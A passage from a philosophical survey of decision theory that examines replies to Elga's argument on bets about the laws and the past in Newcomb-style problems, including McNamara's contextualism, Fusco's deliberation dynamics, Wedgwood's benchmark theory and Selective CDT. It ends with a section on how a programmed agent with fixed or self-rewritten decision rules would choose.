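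In "Betting on the laws", the question is whether D is true, so you should endorse D. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the question is what the opaque box contains, so you should take both boxes.

Bets on the past are harder because they raise two questions. McNamara works through a version of "Betting on the past", and the same reasoning applies to "Newcomb on the past". You could ask whether H is true, and the dominance argument then favours keeping your hand down. But you could also ask whether D is true and, if it isn't, whether H is:

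| | D is true | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: raise your hand | M | M | 0 |
| A2: keep it down | T | M + T | T |

These answers also meet the three conditions, and keeping your hand down no longer dominates, because M is bigger than T in the first column. You can't hold both sets of answers fixed, since D and H together rule out keeping your hand down.

When questions compete like this, McNamara uses their finest common coarsening, which is the most detailed question that draws only distinctions they both draw. Here that question draws no distinctions at all, so nothing is held fixed beyond what you already believe. Every ranking of the remaining worlds by similarity is then admissible, and you spread your credence over the rankings as if you were drawing worlds from an urn one at a time without putting them back, with the chance of drawing each world proportional to your credence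 in it. The first world you draw in which you raise your hand is the one that would have been actual if you had raised it. The chance that H is true in that world is your credence in H given that you raise your hand, which is what EDT uses.

Like EDT, then, McNamara's theory implies that you should raise your hand in "Newcomb on the past". So he ends up rejecting Two-box, even though he is free to use a different supposition function in each case. He doesn't regard this as a loss. He thinks Elga is wrong that the dominance argument applies equally to bets on the past and to Newcomb's problem, because in bets on the past one option dominates only on some admissible readings.

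The rule probably doesn't distinguish the two problems. McNamara argues that "Is the predictor right?" can't be a competing question in Newcomb's problem, because you believe that you have the power to make her wrong, and because holding the answer fixed would let the past vary with your choice. But someone who is certain of determinism can instead ask whether the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entailed that the prediction would match the choice. She can't influence the answer. Each answer is compatible with taking one box or both, and settles how much money she gets from each option. This question also competes with the one about the contents of the box, and their finest common coarsening again draws no distinctions. By McNamara's rule, she should then follow EDT and take one box.

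He can't exclude this question for letting the past vary, since holding D fixed in "Newcomb on the past" also lets it vary. He could say that nobody facing the two boxes would think of the question, whereas Elga's case mentions D explicitly. But then a determinist should take both boxes until someone points the question out to her, and one box afterwards, although she has learned nothing new about the predictor or the money. The rule needs an account of which questions a decision raises, both here and for mixed bets on the past and the laws, which Elga expected to be the hard cases for any contextualist.

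## Letting beliefs change during deliberation, and comparing options state by state

One can also resist Elga's proof without revising counterfactuals. Fusco argues that the proof wrongly assumes you evaluate both of Elga's cases with the same credences. Benchmark theory instead gives up expected utility and scores each option by how it compares with the alternatives in the same state of the world.

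### Death in Damascus

Fusco starts from a feature of CDT that Gibbard and Harper illustrated with the case "Death in Damascus". You are in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo when you learn that Death is coming for you. Death follows an appointment book written weeks ago, which you can't influence. You are practically certain that the book names whichever city you go to. Surviving is worth 10 to you and dying 0.

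Say your credence that the book names Damascus is 0.6. CDT then values going to Damascus at 4 and going to Aleppo at 6, so you set off for Aleppo. But as you walk, you become more confident that you will end up in Aleppo, and therefore that the book names Aleppo. Soon Damascus looks better. If you treat the book as certain to match your choice, the value of each city is:

U(city) = 10 × (1 − your credence that you will go there)

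In this case, the values CDT gives your options depend on how likely you think you are to take them, which is called decision dependence. Whichever city you go to, you will think on arrival that you should have gone to the other.

Walking towards Aleppo doesn't make you certain that you will get there, so you can't simply conditionalise on going to Aleppo. Jeffrey conditioning, named after Richard Jeffrey, is the standard rule for evidence that only shifts your credences. You keep your old conditional credences and weight them by your new credences in the options:

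New Cr(X) = Σ New Cr(A) × Old Cr(X | A)

If the walk raises your credence that you will go to Aleppo from 0.4 to 0.8, your credence that the book names Aleppo also rises to 0.8.

Newcomb's problem is also decision-dependent, but this doesn't change how the options rank. The surer you become that you will take both boxes, the less you expect to find the million. This lowers the value of both options equally, so two-boxing stays exactly $1,000 ahead.

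### Two problems in New Jersey

Some cases reverse the structure of "Death in Damascus", so that each option looks better the more you expect to take it. In "Nice Choices in New Jersey", you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday an excellent predictor left money in the town where she expected you to be tonight.

| | She predicted Hoboken | She predicted Secaucus |
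|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $10 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $0 | $15 |

You have been collecting $10 a month from her in Hoboken for years, so your credence that you will stay is 0.75, and so is your credence that she predicted it. Under CDT, the expected value of staying is 0.75 × 10 = 7.50, and that of going is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. Going would have the higher expected value if your credence that you will stay were below 0.6.

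In "Newcomb in New Jersey", a richer predictor put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay. There is also $5 waiting in Secaucus, which you get only if you go.

| | She predicted Hoboken | She predicted Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $20 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $5 |

With the same starting credences, staying is worth 15 and going is worth 20.

Brian Skyrms developed a theory of how your credences should change while you deliberate about problems like these. You calculate the value of the status quo, which is the average value of your options, weighted by how likely you think you are to take each. In "Nice Choices" this is 0.75 × 7.50 + 0.25 × 3.75, or about 6.56. You then raise your credence that you will take any option worth more than the status quo, and lower it for any option worth less. You use Jeffrey conditioning to update your credences about the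 prediction accordingly, which gives the options new values, and you repeat these steps until nothing changes.

Skyrms considers several rules for the size of each step. One of them, which also appears in models of evolution, multiplies your credence in each option by its value divided by the value of the status quo. Applied to the two problems, it gives these credences that you will stay in Hoboken:

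| | Nice Choices | Newcomb in New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After one round | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| After three rounds | 0.997 | 0.54 |
| In the end | 1 | 0 |

So you stay in "Nice Choices" and go to Secaucus in "Newcomb in New Jersey". You start with the same credences in both cases, but they are completely different by the time you act.

### The attack on shared credences

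Fusco thinks Elga's proof overlooks this kind of change. Fusco accepts that it shows nobody can make both of the choices Elga wants while using the same credences to calculate expected utility. But to show that CDT is mistaken, the proof would have to establish that nobody who *starts* with the same credences can end up making both choices, and Fusco rejects that claim.

Fusco defends a modest exception to the idea that rational beliefs don't depend on what you want. What you could win is relevant to what you will do, which is evidence about what a good predictor has predicted.

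To apply this to Elga's cases, Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor. H is then the proposition that D, given the state of the world in 1900, predicts that you raise your hand. You don't know whether D is true or what it predicts about you. Deliberation can change your beliefs about what D predicts without changing your credence that D is true. In the running example, your credence in D is 0.9 and your choice is no evidence about whether D is true. If you become certain that you will raise your hand, your credence in D stays at 0.9 but your credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If you become certain that you will keep it down, your credence in H falls to 0.05.

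Fusco also accepts the two entries that Elga sets to zero. The best argument for keeping them at zero under any supposition, Fusco suggests, is that these combinations have no chance of happening, and your credences should follow the chances even when you are only supposing something. So this reply doesn't need impossible worlds. On Fusco's account, your credences can move towards raising your hand in "Betting on the laws" and towards keeping it down in "Newcomb on the past". (If you face both bets at once, Fusco counts that as a third problem with its own payoffs.)

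### Must you endorse D, or may you?

Bet says that you *should* endorse D, and Fusco's theory probably does not go that far. Fusco departs from Skyrms over "Nice Choices". Skyrms's process leaves you with $10 in Hoboken because your starting credences favoured staying. To reach the $15, you would have to become more confident that you will go to Secaucus, even though this at first lowers the value of the status quo from about 6.56 to 6. Fusco would let you accept this initial drop. This more permissive theory lets you choose any ratifiable option, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives once you are nearly certain that you will take it. Staying and going are both ratifiable in "Nice Choices", so you may do either.

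Similarly, Fusco says that your credences can "permissibly evolve" towards endorsing D. This satisfies Bet only if the theory also rules out denying D.

Whether it does depends on your credences when you suppose each option. Besides the two zeros, Fusco commits to only one constraint on these credences, which is that supposing an option doesn't change your credence in a state you are certain is causally independent of your choice. The constraint makes endorsing D worth 0.9 and denying it worth 0.1 whatever you expect to do, so you should endorse D. Applied to H, it makes keeping your hand down better by T, so you should keep it down.

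But Elga's second result shows that if your credence in D is above 1/2, no supposition function can do both of these things and keep the zeros. That result is about your credences at a single moment. Since your credence in D stays at 0.9 throughout your deliberation, the conflict remains however much your other credences change.

Elga's first proof also applies at each moment of deliberation. Fusco says that in "Newcomb on the past", keeping your hand down is better whatever you think you are likely to do. As in the proof, this requires a ≤ d − b at every moment, so endorsing D (worth a) is never better than denying it (worth d + f).

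Skyrms's process therefore never moves you towards endorsing D. With Lewis's miracles, denying D is better even if you are certain that you will endorse it, so endorsing D isn't ratifiable.

The New Jersey pair makes the reply look stronger than it is. With a credence of 0.75 that you will stay, staying is already better in "Nice Choices" (7.50 against 3.75) and going is better in "Newcomb in New Jersey" (20 against 15), so deliberation only strengthens preferences you had at the start. In Elga's pair, no credences favour both choices, so deliberation would have to reverse one preference.

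Fusco could ask for less, and require only that each of the choices Elga wants is ratifiable. A rule of supposition can achieve this by holding the laws fixed when you expect to raise your hand and the past fixed when you expect to keep it down. With the numbers from the running example and the usual prizes, the values are:

| | Endorse D | Deny D | Hand up for H | Hand down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
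| You are certain that you will raise your hand | 0.9 | 0.1 | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| You are certain that you will keep it down | 0 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Endorsing D and keeping your hand down in "Newcomb on the past" are now both ratifiable, but so are the opposite choices. The bottom row shows that someone who is certain that she will deny D has no reason to reconsider, although she is 90% sure that D is true. No other rule can avoid this. If keeping your hand down is ratifiable for every pair of prizes, then a ≤ d − b when you are certain that you will keep it down, and it follows as before that denying D is ratifiable too.

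So Fusco's permissive theory can at most permit you to endorse D, which falls short of Bet. On Skyrms's version, your starting credences would determine whether you endorse or deny D. With the rule in the table, someone who begins almost certain that she will keep her hand down ends up denying D. It is hard to see why a habit of keeping your hand down should make it rational to deny a theory you believe.

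Fusco doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had chosen differently, and argues that the theory doesn't need to. If you are certain that D is true and that the predictor in "Nice Choices" used it, you can still work out where to go without answering that question, but only because your winnings there depend only on the prediction and where you go. In Elga's cases, your winnings depend on D and H themselves, so you can't calculate each option's value without saying how your credences in D and H change when you suppose that you take it.

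Joyce thinks you have no real decision to make if D is true. Fusco thinks that even if the past has made one of your options impossible, you can choose which option you justifiably believe is impossible. If you couldn't, Fusco would share Joyce's doubt that you are making a decision.

### Benchmark theory

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood proposes a non-suppositional theory on which all that matters is how your options compare with each other in the state of the world you are actually in. You shouldn't choose an option because it suggests that you are in a fortunate state. The title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where Frodo wishes he had lived in better times, and Gandalf replies that all we can decide is what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood takes the "time" we have to be the state of the world, which we can't affect.

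The theory therefore gives each state a benchmark, b(S), which is the average value of your options in that state. An option's score is the amount by which you expect it to beat the benchmark, given that you take it:

Score(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × (V(A & S) − b(S))

The conditional credences are the ones EDT uses. In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is 1,000,500 if the million is there and 500 if it isn't. One-boxing is 500 below the benchmark in both states and two-boxing is 500 above it, so two-boxing is the better choice however accurate the predictor is.

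Wedgwood designed the theory to improve on CDT in cases like Andy Egan's "Psychopath Button", where you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like all psychopaths to die unless you are one yourself, and you are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If you start out more than 90% confident that you aren't a psychopath, CDT tells you to press the button, which will almost certainly kill you. The benchmark is −45 if you are a psychopath and 5 if you aren't. Given that you press, you are a psychopath and score −45, which is worse than the −5 you score as a non-psychopath given that you don't press, so you shouldn't press.

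### Why the theory satisfies both principles

In "Betting on the laws", the benchmark is 0.5 whether D is true or false, since one option always pays 1 and the other 0. With a credence of 0.9 in D:

- Endorse D: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.4
- Deny D: 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4

So you should endorse D, as Bet requires. This assumes that your choice gives you no evidence about D, but EDT needs a similar assumption too.

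In "Newcomb on the past", the benchmark is M + T/2 if H is true and T/2 if it is false. In both states, raising your hand is T/2 below the benchmark and keeping it down is T/2 above. With the usual prizes, the scores are −500 and 500, so you should keep your hand down, as Two-box requires.

Elga's proof doesn't apply to the theory because the theory multiplies the conditional credences by differences from a benchmark instead of by utilities. In EDT, your higher credence in H gives raising your hand a large advantage. Here the benchmark is M higher if H is true than if H is false, so subtracting it cancels that advantage.

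The result depends on how you divide up the states. Suppose you divide them by both D and H. If both are true, you can't keep your hand down, so that option has no value to average. Wedgwood assumes that every option has a value in every state, which rules out this division. If you averaged only the possible options instead, whatever you did would score 0 in any state where D is true, because it would be the only option there. Denying D would then score 0.05 and endorsing it −0.05, because of the 10% of your credence on which D is false. So a defender of the theory needs a reason to use the coarser states other than that they give the right answer.

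Satisfying Two-box also has a drawback in Ahmed's "Betting on the past". The benchmark there is 5.50 if P is true and −5.50 if it is false. The payoff from raising your hand is 4.50 above the benchmark in both states, so benchmark theory recommends raising it and losing a dollar for certain. Like CDT, benchmark theory always recommends a dominant option when there are only two options.

### Counterexamples to benchmark theory

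Wedgwood describes a case where the theory's advice is controversial even with only two options. You must take the left box or the right box, and a reliable predictor has filled them. If she predicted left, the left box contains $100 and the right box $120. If she predicted right, the left box contains $1,000 and the right box $500. Taking the left box scores −10 and taking the right box scores −250, so under the theory you should take the left box and get $100, although you could expect $500 from the right one. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, but reports that many other philosophers don't.

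Elga thinks a counterexample by Robert Bassett is an especially serious challenge. Schwarz gives several others in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. In one, the only change to "Psychopath Button" is that killing the psychopaths is worth 100 to you instead of 10 if you aren't one. Pressing still scores −45, but not pressing now scores −50, so the theory implies that you should press. Schwarz isn't sure that pressing is wrong in the original case. But if the reason not to press is that it will almost certainly kill you, how much you would have enjoyed surviving shouldn't matter.

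The theory has further problems when there are more than two options. Suppose you add a third option to the original case, worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you aren't. This lowers the benchmarks to −100 and 0. Pressing the button now scores 10 and not pressing scores 0, so according to the theory, adding an option that nobody would want has made it rational to press.

Wedgwood gives two replies. The first is that a new option can legitimately change how you rank the others, because the theory evaluates options by comparing them with the available alternatives. Schwarz agrees this can happen in general, but thinks it clearly shouldn't happen here. Wedgwood's second reply is that you should leave out options that another option dominates, and options you are virtually certain you will never take. This removes the awful option, since not pressing is better in both states.

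Schwarz objects that the theory itself sometimes favours a dominated option. In his example, you can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin, who faces the same choice in another room, will do the same as you.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
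| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks are 40, 30 and 100. Pressing red scores −35, pressing green scores −30 and pressing neither scores −40. So the theory recommends green, which will almost certainly get you nothing, even though pressing neither would guarantee you $60. If a dominated option can score best, it is hard to justify excluding dominated options before you calculate the scores. Excluding green doesn't lead to the $60 either. If you compare only red and neither, pressing red scores −27.50 and pressing neither scores −70, so the theory recommends red, which has an expected payoff of $5.

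In another of Schwarz's cases, no option dominates any other, so the rule about dominated options doesn't apply:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |

You can expect $10 if you press either button and nothing if you don't. But the benchmarks for red, green and neither are 5, 5 and −10, so pressing red or green scores 5, while pressing neither scores 10. The theory recommends pressing neither only because pressing green would have been disastrous if your twin had pressed neither.

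Wedgwood also suggests a more cautious version, which uses the average of each subset of the remaining options as a benchmark and rejects an option only if it loses on every benchmark. This version would still permit pressing neither, because that option wins when the benchmark is the average of all three options.

Elga's two cases have only two options each, so these problems with third options don't affect benchmark theory's verdicts there. But a causal decision theorist who adopts benchmark theory to keep Bet and Two-box also has to accept its advice about the buttons, a problem she didn't have under CDT.

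## Near-certain predictions and combined bets

A predictor who is right 99.99% of the time is hard to tell apart from one who can't be wrong. EDT treats them almost alike, valuing one-boxing at $999,900 and two-boxing at $1,100 with the first predictor, compared with $1,000,000 and $1,000 with the second. CDT with Lewis's miracles recommends taking both boxes with either predictor. Theories that combine elements of EDT and CDT may have to treat the two predictors differently, and any particular cutoff between them is hard to justify. Some of these theories also have trouble when a single choice settles two bets at once.

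### A small drop from certainty

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1984 that a tiny drop in your credence that the prediction is correct can't change what you ought to do. He was objecting to a view many people find tempting, that you should take one box if the predictor is certain to be right and both boxes otherwise. If the predictor is certain to be right, one-boxers leave with $999,000 more than two-boxers. It would be strange if a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake made two-boxing the better choice.

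Ahmed goes further in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015). He grants that distinguishing infallible from fallible predictors is intuitively attractive, but argues that acting on the distinction is irrational and that the intuition is a case of a well-documented cognitive illusion.

Sandgren and Williamson reply that Selective CDT excludes outcomes because they would break a law of nature, not because you are confident in the predictor. If you are sure that the predictor got it right this time but think the laws allow her to be wrong, you exclude nothing and take both boxes. But if you are certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, you exclude two outcomes: taking both boxes and finding the million, and taking one box and finding nothing. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000. Seidenfeld's objection therefore returns in a new form, based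 on certainty about the laws instead of certainty about the predictor.

### "Betting on the past 3"

Sandgren and Williamson raise this problem themselves with a variant of Ahmed's case. P is again a proposition about the past and the laws, and you choose between two bets on it:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | −$1 |
| Second bet | $2 | −$10 |

This time you are only 99% confident that P, if true, determines that you take the second bet, and 99% confident that P, if false, determines that you take the first. Perhaps you aren't quite sure of determinism, or perhaps you think the laws are deterministic apart from an occasional chance event. So the first bet could win $10 lawfully, though it very probably won't. They offer three accounts of when it is futile to aim at an outcome:

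- On the strict analysis, you must be certain that the outcome would break a law. You aren't, so you count all four outcomes. If you think P is as likely as not, the first bet is worth $4.50 and the second −$4, so you take the first.
- On the threshold analysis, high confidence is enough. If the threshold is 0.99 or lower, you leave out the $10 gain and the $10 loss. The first bet is then worth −$1 and the second $2, so you take the second.
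- On the knowledge analysis, you leave out an outcome if you know that it would break a law. Two people who are both 99% confident can get different advice, because one of them knows this and the other doesn't.

Sandgren and Williamson defend the strict analysis. They say that a drop from certainty can mean that an impossible outcome has become possible, and that causal decision theorists already give weight to unlikely outcomes, such as finding the million after taking both boxes.

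The difficulty is how much depends on the 1% chance that the past leaves your choice open. Suppose that, if it does, you are equally likely to take either bet, whether or not P is true. Then people who take the first bet lose about 95 cents on average, and people who take the second gain $1.94. A two-boxer will not mind this much, since she is used to hearing that people who choose as she does end up poorer. But when she adopted Selective CDT, she also accepted that it is foolish to pursue a prize that the laws prevent her from getting. She now has to explain why it is sensible to pursue one when there is a 99% probability that they do.

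A threshold avoids that question but raises the question of why confidence of 0.99 should count and 0.9899 should not. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap, so that in some cases it is indeterminate what you ought to do. Vagueness doesn't help with large prizes. If the first bet paid $10 million instead of $10, about one in two hundred of the people who took it would win, and the average across everyone who took it would be about $50,000, but a threshold of 0.99 would still leave the prize out of consideration.

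The knowledge analysis can handle this, because on some views you need better evidence to know something when more is at stake. The analysis follows Brian Weatherson's proposal that a decision table may take for granted whatever you know. But you can't know something false, so if the laws leave your choice open after all, you never knew that the $10 was out of reach, and you had no way to discover that you were using the wrong table.

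### The lottery of predictors

Ahmed also has an argument that is meant to push such theories all the way to EDT. Any fallible predictor, he says, can be redescribed as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. For a 99% predictor, imagine a hundred tickets, of which ninety-nine are for the infallible predictor and one is for her hopeless colleague. If you leave out impossible outcomes, the values are:

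| | Certainly right | Certainly wrong | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The last column is what EDT recommends for the original problem. So anyone who leaves out impossible outcomes and accepts the redescription should take one box whenever the predictor has a good record.

Sandgren and Williamson reject the redescription because selective CDT uses dependency hypotheses, and "the predictor is right" isn't one. A dependency hypothesis has to settle what you would get from each option, but "the predictor is right" leaves open what is in the opaque box. Whether she is right may also depend on what you do. If she predicted that you would take one box and you do, she is right, but she would have been wrong if you had taken both.

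This is a good answer when the lottery is only a way of describing an ordinary predictor. It is less convincing if somebody really held the lottery yesterday and installed one of two machines, where the laws guarantee that one is always right and the other always wrong. What you would get still depends only on the contents of the box, so on the strict analysis you leave nothing out and take both boxes. If the hundredth ticket had also been for the perfect machine, you would take only one. Changing one ticket in a hundred turns a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a $999,000 advantage for one-boxing, which is the kind of jump Seidenfeld complained about.

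Solomon accepts that Selective CDT deals with Ahmed's counterexamples and leaves room for deliberation under determinism, but doubts that it can achieve its third aim of recommending two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. It already fails to recommend two-boxing in the case of the perfect machine. Sandgren and Williamson could deny that this case is a proper Newcomb problem, but many two-boxers wouldn't expect their argument to stop applying because the predictor got better.

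### Kment's weighting

Kment's theory averages EDT's and CDT's values according to how likely you think it is that the past settles your choice, so it handles "Betting on the past 3" without a sudden switch. Under the same assumptions as before, the values of the two bets are:

| Credence that the past settles your choice | Selective CDT, strict (first, second) | Kment (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
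| 1 | −1.00, 2.00 | −1.00, 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.50, −4.00 | −0.89, 1.88 |
| 0.85 | 4.50, −4.00 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 4.50, −4.00 | 2.67, −2.00 |

Kment's advice also changes, but only at a credence of 0.85, where the bets are equally good and nothing is lost by switching.

The theory still has a jump elsewhere. Suppose you are sure that the past does not settle whether you take one box or both, but gives one of these choices a 99% chance, and you don't know which. If that chance rises to 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on, both options stay open as long as it is below 100%. With a credence of 0.5 that the million is in the box, taking one box is still worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Once you become certain that the past settles your choice, these values change at once to $990,000 and $11,000.

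Kment answers that this sudden change in the values is less surprising than it looks. It is explained by an equally sudden change in your credence that the million is there, on the assumption that an option is open.

This shows where the jump occurs but doesn't make it reasonable, because Seidenfeld can ask why you should use credences that behave this way. In practice few people would reach the jump, since Kment's theory recommends one box if you even slightly suspect that the past determines your choice.

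Dorr's theory has a similar jump, since it recommends taking both boxes if the laws leave the predictor any room for error, and one if they leave none. Seidenfeld's objection doesn't apply to EDT or to CDT with Lewis's miracles, which each give the same advice whether or not the predictor could be wrong. The objection is most damaging to Selective CDT, whose supporters have to pick one of three analyses that each have a serious problem. To answer it, they would need to explain why an impossible prize differs from an extremely unlikely one in some way that matters to a chooser, beyond the difference in probability. It isn't enough to say that hoping for an impossible prize is wishful, because hoping for an extremely unlikely one is fairly wishful too.

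### One choice that settles both bets

The other test concerns theories that yield both of Elga's verdicts by treating his two cases differently. Elga asks what a theory that holds the laws fixed in one case and the past fixed in the other would recommend in hybrid cases that combine the two. A theory with a single supposition function has no difficulty here because it uses the same credences throughout, so the value of an option in the combined case is the sum of its values in the separate cases.

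Fusco works through a combined case by adding up the payoffs of the two New Jersey problems:

| | Both predicted Hoboken | Both predicted Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

If s is your credence that you will go to Secaucus, and therefore also your credence that both predictors expected you there, then staying is worth 30(1 − s) and going is worth 25 − 5s. These are equal when s is 0.2. You start at 0.25, where going is slightly better ($23.75 against $22.50), so Skyrms's process ends with you going to Secaucus and getting $20. If you had started at 0.15, it would have ended with you staying in Hoboken and getting $30. Fusco's permissive theory allows either choice, since each looks best once you are sure you will make it. EDT recommends staying in Hoboken.

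Fusco doesn't think any of these answers betrays CDT, because neither option dominates. The same can be true when you combine Elga's cases. Let k be the amount you win for being right about D:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M + k | M | k | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | M + T + k | T | T + k |

If D is false, keeping your hand down is better by T + k. If D is true, it is better only if T is bigger than k, since you give up k to get T. So the dominance argument applies only when the small prize, T, is bigger than the stake on the laws, k. Otherwise, it doesn't settle the choice. Bet and Two-box don't settle it either, because each is about someone who wants only one of these things.

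A decision theory still has to recommend something. Take the earlier example, in which your credence in D is 0.9, with a million for M, a thousand for T and $2,000 for k:

| | Raise your hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 951,800 | 51,200 |
| Kment | 910,727 | 92,273 |
| Past held fixed, with miracles | 500,900 | 502,100 |
| Past and laws both held fixed, with impossible worlds | 501,800 | 501,200 |

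Someone who likes both of Elga's verdicts probably wants the last row. There, the million doesn't affect the comparison, and you weigh a good chance of $2,000 against a certain $1,000. If k were only $100, you would keep your hand down. But that row gives weight to outcomes in which you keep your hand down even though D and H are both true, so a theory that excludes impossible outcomes can't reproduce it.

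Fusco wants a similar trade-off without the impossible worlds. In her version, you again start out confident that D predicts a lowered hand, and you consider raising it for $2,000. She first says that raising it would probably gain you nothing, which is right if D would then have been false. But in her payoff table for the example, raising your hand earns the $2,000 whatever D predicts, which is right only if D would still have been true. Her theory needs an assumption about whether D would still have been true, and longer deliberation won't supply it.

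Joyce's view gives an answer, but an unattractive one. As Fusco reads it, you have no real decision if D is true, so you should consider only the columns where D is false and keep your hand down however large k is. In Kment's example, you are almost certain of determinism and must bet for or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and so bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

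Benchmark theory also has a problem here, because the combined payoffs depend on both D and H, and any division of the states by both includes some that rule out an option. McNamara's contextualism does better. Under his conditions, the question to hold fixed appears to be whether D is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. Holding that fixed favours raising your hand by as much as EDT does, so his theory gives an answer, but only by giving up what a two-boxer wanted from it.

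### The "Bonus Newcomb Problem"

Elga compares his proof to an argument of Solomon's based on the "Bonus Newcomb Problem". In a simple version, you receive a bonus on top of what you get from the usual boxes if the past settled that you would take one box. You can't influence what the past settled, so a two-boxer should ignore the bonus and take both boxes as usual.

Even if she also gives no weight to impossible combinations and thinks the past may have settled her choice, she can still two-box in the ordinary problem. Say she has a credence of 0.25 that the past settled one-boxing, 0.25 that it settled two-boxing and 0.5 that it settled neither. When she supposes that she takes one box, she splits the 0.25 for two-boxing equally between the other two possibilities. When she supposes that she takes both, she does the same with the 0.25 for one-boxing. She leaves her credence in the million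 unchanged each time, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is still $1,000 higher.

This doesn't work once the bonus is included. Her credence that the past settled her choice is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 on the supposition that she takes one box, and it has to be 0 on the supposition that she takes both. One-boxing therefore gains 0.375 times the bonus, so any bonus above about $2,667 makes it the better option. However she divides the credence, a big enough bonus will make one-boxing better unless, on the supposition that she takes one box, she is certain that the past didn't settle her choice.

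Selective CDT does worse, because the size of the bonus hardly affects what it recommends. Suppose a determinist thinks the million is as likely as not to be in the box, and her predictor is 99% accurate. In the ordinary problem her hypotheses cover only the contents of the box, and she takes both boxes. If she is also offered one cent if the past settled that she takes *both* boxes, her payoff depends on what the past settled, so her hypotheses must include it. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.01, so she takes one box.

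Sandgren and Williamson could avoid this by always using the finer hypotheses, but then their determinist would take one box without the cent. They could also keep the coarse hypotheses for the boxes and use finer ones for the bonus, but then they would be using different credences for two parts of one payoff, and they would need a rule for payoffs that don't divide into parts. Anyone who wants to switch suppositions between Elga's cases would need a rule too. They would have to choose one that fixes what to hold constant for any table of payoffs, without first checking which answer it gives.

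## Whether a program with fixed dispositions can avoid two-boxing

A deterministic program can't depart from its code, so even a programmer who accepts causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to write a program that takes only one box, as long as she writes it before the predictor examines it.

### Before and after the prediction

CDT favours writing a one-boxing program before the predictor fills the boxes, but a two-boxing program afterwards. By then, nothing the programmer writes can affect what the boxes contain, and a two-boxing program gets $1,000 more than a one-boxing program would.

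*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reports that most decision theorists don't count this reversal against CDT, because the programmer loses control over the million between the two choices. EDT has a similar reversal if both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist would pay to commit herself to one box before she sees the contents, but she takes both after seeing them.

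Now suppose that a CDT agent can rewrite its own decision rule, and that it first thinks about Newcomb's problem on a Wednesday. One predictor examined it on Monday and has already filled her boxes. Another will examine it on Friday. If p is its credence that Monday's predictor left a million, CDT values the possible rules like this:

| New rule | Monday's boxes | Friday's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1,000,000p | 990,000 |
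| Always take both | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Take one box only if the predictor examined the agent after the rewrite | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | 990,000 |

The agent therefore adopts the last rule. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), a reader called dxu calls an agent rewritten this way "Son-of-CDT". The new agent still takes both boxes from Monday's predictor, even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite and everything that followed from it, and so left the opaque box empty.

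Rewriting itself again won't help, because the agent would judge each rewrite by what it could still affect. dxu doesn't think this is sane behaviour. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent treats the two predictors differently because Wednesday's rewrite influences only one of them. Still, a CDT agent would not turn itself into a general one-boxer.

### Three ways for a program to do otherwise

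Here is a constructed example, much simpler than any real AI system. A program has the numbers 6 and 7 in memory. Its code adds them and gives output 1 (take one box) if the total is odd, or output 2 (take both) if it is even. Yesterday the predictor read the two numbers, did the same sum, and put a million in the opaque box only if the total was odd. Elga's two propositions become:

- D: the machine runs this code faithfully.
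- H: the stored state, so run, yields output 1.

D and H together entail output 1, just as Elga's originals entail that you raise your hand. Both are true here, so the program takes one box and gets $1,000,000. To suppose that it gives output 2 instead, you have to change something:

| What is different | D | H | Payoff from output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored state: the memory holds 6 and 8 | true | false | $1,000 |
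| The execution: a fault turns the answer around | false | true | $1,001,000 |
| What the code computes: 6 + 7 is even | true | false | $1,000 |

Changing the program's stored state favours taking one box. This is like Dorr's approach, which keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. If you change the program's execution instead, the change is like one of Lewis's miracles and favours taking both boxes. If you change what the code computes, the predictor's sum also comes out even, so she leaves the box empty.

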